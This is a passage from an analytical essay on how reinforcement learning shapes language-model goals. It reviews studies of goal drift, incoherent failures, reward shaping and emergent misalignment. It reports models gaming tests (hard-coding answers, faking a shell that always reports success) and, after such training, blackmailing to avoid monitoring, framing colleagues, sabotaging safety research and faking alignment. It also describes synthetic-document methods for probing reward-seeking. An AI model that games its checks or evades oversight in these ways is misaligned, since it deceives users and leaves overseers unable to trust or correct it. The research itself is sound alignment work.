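The arithmetic of long tasks makes this plausible. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. Improving each step to 95% raises its success rate to 60%. The base model could have solved that task with enough tries, so under pass@k the improvement would count as bringing out an existing ability. With 30 steps, the base model would succeed about once in a billion attempts and the improved one about 21% of the time. In practice that is a new ability, though each step only became more reliable. Developers would have to start with shorter tasks, because the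 base model would almost never complete the 30-step one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its base.

The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent at what it can already do and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its ability. Most of the experiments used fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence about the limits of much longer training.

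### Building a skill and selecting a goal

Suppose the more pessimistic camp is right, and reinforcement learning can hardly build a skill at all. It could still decide what a model uses its skills for. A skill such as bookkeeping consists of thousands of things to get right, and learning it takes a great deal of information. Choosing among goals that the model can already represent takes very little:

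bits needed = log₂(number of goals)

Choosing one goal out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million about 20. A pretrained model has already read about programmers who want a correct program and programmers who want the tests to pass, so reinforcement learning only has to make one of these motives more likely to govern the model's work. A training process too weak to teach bookkeeping may therefore be strong enough to determine whether the model repairs the invoicing program or special-cases the tests.

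The Thinking Machines argument gives this some theoretical support, since it describes the bits in a reward as identifying one of a set of possible reward functions. But a model can identify what the grader rewards without wanting it. Turner's cleaning robot could learn from its rewards to care about rubbish and never about the reward itself. The comparisons of GEPA, GRPO and base models don't settle the question either, because they measured the models' performance, not their goals.

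The bits must also distinguish a real repair from a trick, which they do only when the two earn different rewards. If that happens in one attempt in 100, a run of 320,000 attempts contains 3,200 such attempts, which is plenty.

The same arithmetic applies to the prompt. "Fix the rounding error and leave the file format alone" is about a dozen tokens. At 3 bits each, that is enough to single out one goal among tens of billions, so a prompt also carries more than enough information to select a model's goal. Counting bits therefore can't show whether the weights or the context will determine the goal, because both carry enough information to do so. It does show that the weakness of reinforcement learning is a poor reason to expect the prompt to determine it.

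A model can also apply the wrong rule even when its context contains all the information it needs. Llama did this with the alternating labels in Confavreux and colleagues' experiment, although every label was correct.

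## Whether long reasoning pursues one objective consistently

A model's reasoning may not pursue one objective consistently, although people who think reasoning makes up for imprecise training and people who think training sets the goal both tend to assume it does. Suppose the same model repairs the invoicing program 30 times. It might correct the rounding in 20 runs, special-case the tests in four, and get the totals right but change the file format in the other six. No single standard would predict all 30 results, so the model's effective objective would only roughly summarize what it does.

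### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they fail. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times, without changing its weights, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around their own average. The main measure in the paper is the share of the error that comes from variance:

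incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is 0 when a model fails the same way every time and 1 when its failures have no pattern.

On coding tasks, a result is a list of passed and failed tests. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). If the invoicing repair had two checks, one for the totals and one for the file format, a model that always corrected the totals but always changed the format would fail half the checks with an incoherence of 0. A model that passed each check half the time would fail just as many on average, but with an incoherence of 50%.

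On multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability:

average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the right answer, f is the model's probabilities for the options in one run, f̄ is a geometric average of f over all runs, and D measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The term with y corresponds to squared bias and the other to variance.

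The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

### Less consistent failures in longer reasoning

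In all these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected almost every time they asked.

In the coding measure, incoherence on a single test equals the model's pass rate, so it falls as the test gets harder. A rise in overall incoherence means that more of the failures are on tests the model sometimes passes. One commenter called the trend trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but more mistakes alone would not raise this measure.

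Difficulty could still affect the result in other ways, because models reason longer about hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may come from the questions themselves, since a long argument can make more of the answer options look right than a short one. This explanation is plausible for multiple-choice questions but less obviously applies to software repairs, where errors were also less consistent in runs with more actions.

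Yet when Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible because a larger budget gives the model more room to reason on every question, whereas without a change in budget, a run may be long because the model is stuck. The researchers think the model probably uses some of the extra room to backtrack and correct errors, but they can't be sure because the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

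A simple model shows how much correction matters. Let e be the distance between the model's current course and the one it should be on, and let each step of reasoning keep a fraction a of that distance and add some noise with variance σ²:

eₜ₊₁ = a · eₜ + noise

If the model never corrects itself, a is 1, and after 1,000 steps the variance is 1,000σ². If it removes a tenth of the distance at each step, a is 0.9, and the variance levels off at σ² / (1 − a²), or about 5.3σ². Long reasoning therefore doesn't have to be erratic, but it will be if the model seldom corrects itself.

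Averaging several runs also helps. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 runs, the variance fell in proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. This method doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an invoice.

The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. The paper also reports a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, AI models and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent were ranked less coherent, but the survey measured people's impressions rather than actual behaviour.

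### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a small inner optimiser, to see whether a network learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue it reliably. The task was to find the lowest point, b, of a quadratic function in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The matrix A makes this valley curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so a poorly chosen step can lead far uphill. An ordinary program produced 20,000 paths toward b, each with 4,096 short steps of equal length. Transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights learned to predict the next step from the current position, with all numbers written as digits. Each transformer then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

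Bias and variance were both lower in larger transformers, but bias fell much faster, so most of the remaining error was variance. The researchers concluded that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

The experiment's design favours its conclusion. The transformers always chose their most probable token, so the scatter in their end points seems to come from the different starting points and not from randomness in the transformers. If the starting points lay evenly around b, the end points of a transformer that never moved would average out at b. It would show almost no bias and a lot of variance without having learned any objective. The individual paths are better evidence, since larger transformers followed the original program's route for longer.

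Every path in the training data also led to b, so there was no rival objective to learn. In the maze with red doors, the trouble arose because two objectives fitted the training data equally well. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that a small transformer misses b because it lacks the ability to get there, not because it prefers somewhere else. One of the researchers replied that a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but more training would fix a lack of ability, whereas it might only strengthen a preference.

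### Errors in the objective itself

The paper splits bias further:

bias = bias from the training objective + bias in the training objective

The first term is the average departure of the model's behaviour from what training rewards, and the second is the departure of what training rewards from what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful amount of the second, because a multiple-choice question has a known answer and b is the lowest point by definition. Their results therefore can't show that the effect of a badly specified goal fades as models improve. The researchers instead expect the flaw in the objective to make up most of the error as capability grows, because the variance and the departure from the training objective should both shrink toward zero.

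Suppose a grader that never opens the saved files gives a model a constant bias of 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared, and the model's variance starts at 0.16. The total error is 0.20, and 80% of it is variance. If better training cuts the variance to 0.01 but the grader stays the same, the total error falls to 0.05, and 80% of it is squared bias. The model has become more consistent overall, and it also ignores the file format more consistently.

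The measure can miss this kind of error. If the special-cased patch passes its three tests in every run, and those tests are the target, the recorded error is zero.

The main criticism in the LessWrong post is of the word "incoherent". A model that passed every test 99.9% of the time would have an incoherence of 99.9%, though nobody would call it a mess, and a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent. The post's other criticisms are that the paper stresses the few experiments in which larger models were less consistent, and that it draws conclusions about superintelligence that no result of this kind could support. One of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications. Another apologised for a hasty blog post but defended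 the paper, arguing that companies work to reduce total error, not to change its composition, so it is useful to know what the remaining failures look like.

A commenter gave a better reason to care about the measure, which is that it bears on whether models carry their abilities into new situations more reliably than their intended goals. If they did, they should fail competently and consistently, as the game-playing agent did when it ran past the moved coin. Scattered failures are some evidence that they don't. I think that evidence points the right way but is weak, because a model that hid an unwanted goal while researchers were measuring it would look harmless. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repetition on newer ones.

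### Goal drift in agents

Repeated runs show whether a model fails in the same way each time, but not whether it keeps to its goal during one long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated stock-trading job. The system prompt told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and each stock served only one of these goals. The agent then received emails and news articles that pressed it toward the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

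Four models from 2024 drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 over 30 rounds when the prompt stated the profit goal plainly. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the drift, but it worked less well when an agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, but in the hardest version it often failed to sell the wrong stocks it already held.

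To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, agents did worse the more of these replies they had seen. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. These results also count somewhat against *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, which predicts that most inconsistent failures happen because early instructions lose their influence over thousands of tokens. The post proposes a good test, repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure goes away, but it has no data.

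*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift under the original pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Some correctly identified their goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests.

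Drift can also have a direction that comes from training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing instruction and 12 programming tasks, and put comments in the code that argued against the instruction. One instruction told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a repeated security check. Its violations rose from none at the start to 100% by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it showed no such drift. Arike and colleagues had likewise found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. In terms of the decomposition, GPT-5 mini's departures from its instructions were mostly bias, because they all went the same way. (They may also have been closer to what its developers intended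 than the instruction was.)

The most recent agents stay on task much better. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from scratch, typically making around 1,000 model calls per run. A language model judged whether sampled operations still served the task, and found that they did in 100% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. If an agent had even a 1 in 1,000 chance per call of permanently abandoning the task, only about 63% of its operations over 1,000 calls would be on task, so permanent departures must be much rarer than that. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely toward the end, but nearly all of its unplanned work still served the goal.

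Agents can keep to their task and still differ in what they count as doing it well. Kimi K3 and the two GPT models all kept working on the game they had been asked for, but they differed in how they judged whether it was finished. Kimi K3 spent about 64% of its debugging on type checks and isolated unit tests, which never display the game. The two GPT models spent about 90% of theirs on full builds and live tests, and human players strongly preferred their games.

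Models still fail at other long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown". The models rarely recovered, and the meltdowns had no clear link to how full the context was. *Push Your Agent* (2026) found that even strong agents struggle to keep working until they have completed a large stated number of items, which is more a failure of the stopping rule than a change of goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that researchers also lack an agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation.

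### A key with no door

Something that merely looks like a goal can also distract an agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in small mazes that it moved through one square at a time. The paper compared the model's choice at every point with the best move, which could be computed because the whole maze was visible.

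Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental details of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67% of the time.

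The effect is small, since about 97% of the model's moves in the maze without a door were optimal. But it weakens the suggestion that misplaced goals, such as collecting keys for their own sake, occur only in very simple agents, because this model could use keys correctly and was still drawn to one it didn't need. The cause might be training that associates keys with progress, or a prompt that explained what keys do.

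Arghal and colleagues warn that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine an agent's goal. A model in a maze may take a bad route because it misjudges where it is. They therefore trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some moves that don't seem to pursue the goal may be mistakes about location.

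### Consequences for each position

Repetition and checking can remove scattered errors, so inconsistency partly supports the view that reasoning makes up for imprecise training. If a model finds a real repair in 70% of independent runs, at least three of five runs will find one 84% of the time. The drift experiments give this view less support, because they show that everything else in the context, including the agent's own earlier actions, can draw a model away from the goal in its prompt, and that a model can correctly state its goal while failing to act on it.

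The alarming version of the argument, in which crude training produces a powerful optimiser with a bad goal, depends on the model pursuing that goal steadily. A model whose goal changes from run to run can do damage, but it can't easily carry out a plan that takes weeks. This inconsistency offers some protection, though it probably won't last. Companies want agents that stay on task, and the game-building results suggest they are getting them. Menon and colleagues note that agents which resist drift could also be better at sustained deception and harder to correct.

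The evidence favours a weaker claim than that training sets the model's goal. Training seems to leave a model with several dispositions, and the context influences which one governs a particular run. The weights still determine what the dispositions are and how easily each takes over, as the one-sided drift toward security shows. But such a model may not have a single goal for developers to identify.

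The trading experiments give little direct support to Herd's view that a model may deliberately reinterpret its goals. The agents drifted mainly by continuing a pattern, and versions of a model that reasoned before acting usually resisted drift better than versions that didn't. At this level of ability, reflection seems to help a model keep its assigned goal more often than it leads the model to abandon it.

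## What happens to the reasoning when the training reward is changed

The trading experiments changed the context but not the training. Other experiments measure training's influence more directly by changing the training and then giving the models the same tasks. If good reasoning made imprecise training unimportant, models trained on different rewards should make much the same choices.

### The coin at the end of the level

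*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that ran past the moved coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It still dodged enemies and obstacles after the coin had moved.

The reward was correct, but the training levels were flawed because they always put the coin at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed much more variety and kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. These agents were small networks that turned pixels into moves, so the results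 show how training can install the wrong goal but not whether a capable reasoner would keep it.

### Paying for evidence or answering

In tasks from Wu and colleagues, an agent must plan which tools to consult before guessing a hidden value. Each task has four possible answers and six tools, and the agent knows how often each tool gives each result for each answer. A call uses one or two units, and each unit reduces the final reward by 0.5% to 4%. The agent receives what is left if it answers correctly and nothing otherwise. The tools, units per call and budgets vary between tasks, so no fixed sequence of calls works.

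Planning matters because some tools are useful mainly in combination. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, grouped into two pairs. The agent may make two tool calls, each of which reduces the reward by 2%. One tool reveals which pair contains the right answer, and each pair has a specialist tool that distinguishes between its two answers. A shortcut tool gives the right answer 60% of the time. After one call, the agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly if it used the shortcut and only 50% if it used the pair tool. A second call to the right specialist raises that 50% to 100%, whereas the best second call after the shortcut raises the chance to only 73%. An agent that looks only one call ahead starts with the shortcut and earns about 0.70 on average, while one that plans both calls earns 0.96.

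Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small transformers on such tasks, without showing them the best action. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer. The one-step process reward scored each call by its immediate progress, mainly how much it raised confidence in the best answer, with no credit for what later calls achieved. They then tested the models in 1,024 situations where an optimal planner and a short-sighted one choose differently.

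| Training reward | Agreed with the optimal planner | Agreed with the short-sighted planner |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| One-step process | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Process reward that preserves the best choices | 87.9% | 8.8% |

The reward in the last row also scored every step, but by a formula that leaves the ranking of plans unchanged:

step reward = outcome reward + Φ(after the step) − Φ(before it)

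Here Φ is a measure of how promising the situation looks, set to zero once the agent has answered. Over a whole task, every Φ cancels except the first, which the agent's choices can't affect. The researchers distorted Φ by up to 5% of the largest possible reward, and the model still behaved much like the one trained on outcomes. A reward can therefore be inaccurate at every step and do no harm, if its errors don't change which plan earns the most reward.

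### Giving credit for later progress

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how much credit a choice received for progress made after it:

credit = progress now + γ × progress at the next step + γ² × progress at the step after that + …

The reward counts only immediate progress when γ is 0. When γ is 1, the separate gains add up to the agent's final confidence minus its starting confidence, so on average the reward favours the same choices as the outcome reward. In the pairs example, the pair tool gains 0.24 at once and 0.47 on the second call, while the shortcut gains 0.34 and then 0.12. The reward therefore favours the shortcut until γ reaches about 0.28, though this threshold differs between tasks.

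| γ | Agreed with the optimal planner | Agreed with the short-sighted planner | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
| 0.90 | 84.3% | 11.4% | 0.748 |
| 1 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

The models switched from mostly short-sighted to mostly optimal choices between γ = 0.50 and γ = 0.70. The researchers calculated which actions each reward favoured, and these shifted in the same range. At 0.50, the reward failed to single out the best choice in 836 of the 1,024 situations, and at 0.70 it failed in 482. The models' average score changed much less than their choices did, partly because the test situations were ones where the planners disagree. A developer who looked only at scores could easily miss that training had changed how the models make decisions.

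### Similar beliefs and different decisions

The models' beliefs about the hidden answer hardly depended on the reward. Wu and colleagues trained a simple decoder to read those beliefs from each model's internal activity and compared them with the correct probabilities. The error, as a fraction of the normal spread, was 0.021 after outcome training and 0.024 after one-step training. The two models were also about equally good at revising their beliefs when new evidence arrived.

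The two models used those beliefs differently. When the researchers raised only the number of remaining calls, from two to four, the outcome-trained model shifted about 19% of its probability to different actions, close to the 20% that optimal planning required. The other model shifted 2%. In the schematic, the two models interpreted the context c similarly but differed in the score S and the stopping rule T. This counts against the idea that a model that understands its situation well will also judge its options well.

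The two models had different effective objectives, since different standards predicted their choices. One could fairly describe the short-sighted model as also aiming for the right answer but planning less far ahead, which is a milder fault than aiming for a wrong answer.

### The test with a language model

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, describing the tools in words and giving them invented names. They measured how much of a model's probability would have to move to other actions to match each planner. After outcome training, the model was closer to the optimal planner (0.13) than to the short-sighted one (0.19). After one-step training, it was closer to the short-sighted planner (0.11) than to the optimal one (0.27). The same pattern appeared with wordings the models had never seen. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions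 so that they no longer matched the tools, the models resembled neither planner and scored badly, which suggests they had been relying on what the descriptions meant.

The prompt for every task also stated the scoring rule, that only a correct final answer counts, but the model trained on the one-step reward still made short-sighted choices. It had to reply with a single symbol and couldn't reason in writing first, so the test doesn't show whether long reasoning would have helped it use the rule better. Wu and colleagues add that their tasks are small, that they wrote the process rewards by hand, and that the models received exact probabilities and a fixed list of actions. Agents that work with unfamiliar tools over long periods might behave differently.

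### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In these experiments the flaw in the reward affected only the task at hand, but some researchers have found that exploiting a flawed reward can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. The best-known case is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. "Emergent misalignment" is the usual name for broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow fault.

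Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that the model had to cheat to pass. The model could hard-code the expected results or make the program exit before the tests ran, and its prompt hinted at both tricks. It learned to cheat almost every time. In separate tests, it was then more willing to blackmail someone to stop the company from monitoring it, or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

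Other attempts have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights. The models usually learned to cheat, but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In the worst runs where the prompt described the tricks, the models framed a colleague 4% to 27% of the time. When the models learned the tricks from synthetic documents instead, two runs of the same 7-billion-weight model reached 65% and 39%. Answers to general questions about values changed much less.

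Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on many kinds of exploitable programming tasks and let the models discover the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and in some tasks it replaced the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. After training, both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game. But their scores on tests of misbehaviour such as blackmail and sabotage stayed about the same as before training, close to zero in nearly every case.

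Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but no general drive for reward. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first trick they thought of and then stopped, even when a short search would have found a better one. Even training that heavily rewarded cheating didn't produce a model that looked persistently for ways to cheat.

It is unclear why the results differ so much. Both of these models become broadly misaligned when developers train them on insecure code, so they aren't immune to it. The training documents in some of the other experiments may have taught models to see cheating as part of a bad character. The effect may also look more reliable than it is, since one commenter knew of several earlier attempts that failed and were never published.

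### Inoculation prompting

The instructions a model receives during training can change what it learns from the same reward. In inoculation prompting, developers keep a flawed grader but change the training prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour, then remove that request when the model is in use. The model may learn to cheat only when asked, which is less worrying than learning to cheat in general.

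Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* on models that learned by imitating flawed examples. In one experiment, every example solved a coding problem by hard-coding the result of the visible test. Training with an instruction to write code that works only on that test made the model cheat less and solve more problems properly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model was better at writing correct programs than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

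A second paper with the same main title, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), shows that the method can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less.

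When a model is trained to imitate an example, the push on the log-odds of the example's behaviour is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behaviour. If a model hard-codes 5% of its answers normally and 90% when asked to, the request cuts the push from 0.95 to 0.10. As this predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best elicited a behaviour before training usually worked best as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions elicited any cheating beforehand, yet they still worked, so this explanation of inoculation is probably incomplete.

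Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny added an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for wider misbehaviour stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. This fits Turner's claim that what a model learns from a reward depends on what it was processing when it got the reward. It also agrees with the earlier experiment in which GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on honest solutions with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt.

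### Where inoculation falls short

Small changes in the wording of an inoculation prompt can greatly alter its effect. To stop a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes, Wichers and colleagues told it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation in reinforcement learning. Their highest rates of blackmail and framing came from models with inoculation prompts, though they ran each prompt only once.

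Inoculation may also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so unless the prompt included that instruction, and then it nearly always did. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had this effect, though the results varied widely between training runs.

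Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar drawback. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were harmful when the prompt asked for them as Python text.

Most of these models learned from answers they had not written. To come closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Given the exact training instruction, the model then gave harmful answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none when the instructions were harmless or opposite. The improvement didn't appear in every model they tried. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate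 it.

Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to further training. A different set of documents, linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did influence the model's later moral reasoning as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one.

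### How predictable the errors are

Within the trained task, the reward had a strong and fairly predictable influence. Changing only how Wu and colleagues' reward credited later progress reversed most of the models' choices in the test situations, and it was possible to calculate from the reward where this would happen. Agreement with each planner varied by only about two percentage points across five training runs, so the models' short-sightedness was mostly a consistent bias rather than variance between runs.

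Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that forbade cheating in the strongest terms. The models cheated less for a while and then returned to it, without ever mentioning the prohibition in their reasoning. This shows that training can teach a reasoning model to disregard a clear instruction. Because the reward kept favouring cheating, it doesn't show how the models would have treated the same prohibition before that training.

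When a reward fits two goals equally well, it is a poor guide to which one a model will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, clearly preferring colour to shape, though nothing in the reward implied that it would. Wider effects on a model's character are even harder to predict, because they have varied with the model, the training prompt and sometimes the individual run.

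Developers can look for some errors in the reward itself. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method that compares a model's answers at successive checkpoints, uses another model to describe the changes, and keeps the descriptions that best account for the reward. A short list of plainly worded objectives captured over 90% of the behaviour of several reward models. In one case the method revealed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, a change that other methods rarely detected. The method would have helped less with the coin, because nothing in the training levels distinguished the two goals.

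## Whose wishes a trained model follows when grader and user disagree

By moving the coin, Langosco and colleagues found out what their agent had learned. It is harder to find out whether a model is working to help its user or to score well with its grader, because the same work usually does both. Two models might submit the same patch for the rounding in the invoicing program and earn the same reward, even if one corrected it because the user needs accurate bills and the other because the tests check the totals.

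More varied training tasks wouldn't teach a model to serve the user rather than the grader. Putting the coin in different places helped the game-playing agent because the reward moved with the coin. But the reward in any task is the grader's judgement, so a model that correctly predicts this judgement and acts on it never scores lower than one that serves the user. When the user and grader disagree, training favours the model that serves the grader.

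Researchers use the term "reward-seeking" for choosing actions according to what the model believes its grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking because a model can hard-code test answers out of habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well. A reward-seeking model can also pass an honesty test by working out what the test checks.

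### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two kinds of model. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

The easiest way to find out whether a model follows the grader or the user is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes did. When the user's message stated the conflict, GPT-5.5's behaviour favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added a single line labelling the task "subtle_bug", the figures fell to −9 and −5.

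They therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. The method has five steps:

1. Describe an imaginary world in which some authority, such as OpenAI's code grader, prefers a particular coding style.
2. Have a language model turn the description into about 4,600 varied documents, such as news articles, internal memos and scripts for training videos.
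3. Combine two such worlds, in which the grader and another authority prefer opposite styles, and train a copy of the model on both sets of documents.
4. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the code they write.

The documents covered three style choices: list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) or for-loops, double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail at once. The researchers treated none of these choices as having a correct answer. The other authorities were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European Union law. The documents never showed an AI model acting on anyone's preference, because the trained model might have imitated that model.

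### Belief transfer

Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about one authority at a time, but this failed. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that an EU regulation favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer.

A simple formula shows why opposite preferences solve the problem. Let

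log-odds of writing a comprehension = b + g·G + u·U

where G is +1 if the model believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes that the grader prefers loops. U does the same for the user, g and u measure how much each one's wishes count, and b is the model's ordinary tendency. If the documents mention only the grader and the model assumes that the user agrees, then U equals G, and reversing the documents shifts the log-odds by 2(g + u). A model that cares only about the user (g = 0, u = 1) shifts by 2, exactly like a model that cares only about the grader (g = 1, u = 0). If the documents give them opposite preferences, the shift is 2(g − u), which is −2 for the first model and +2 for the second.

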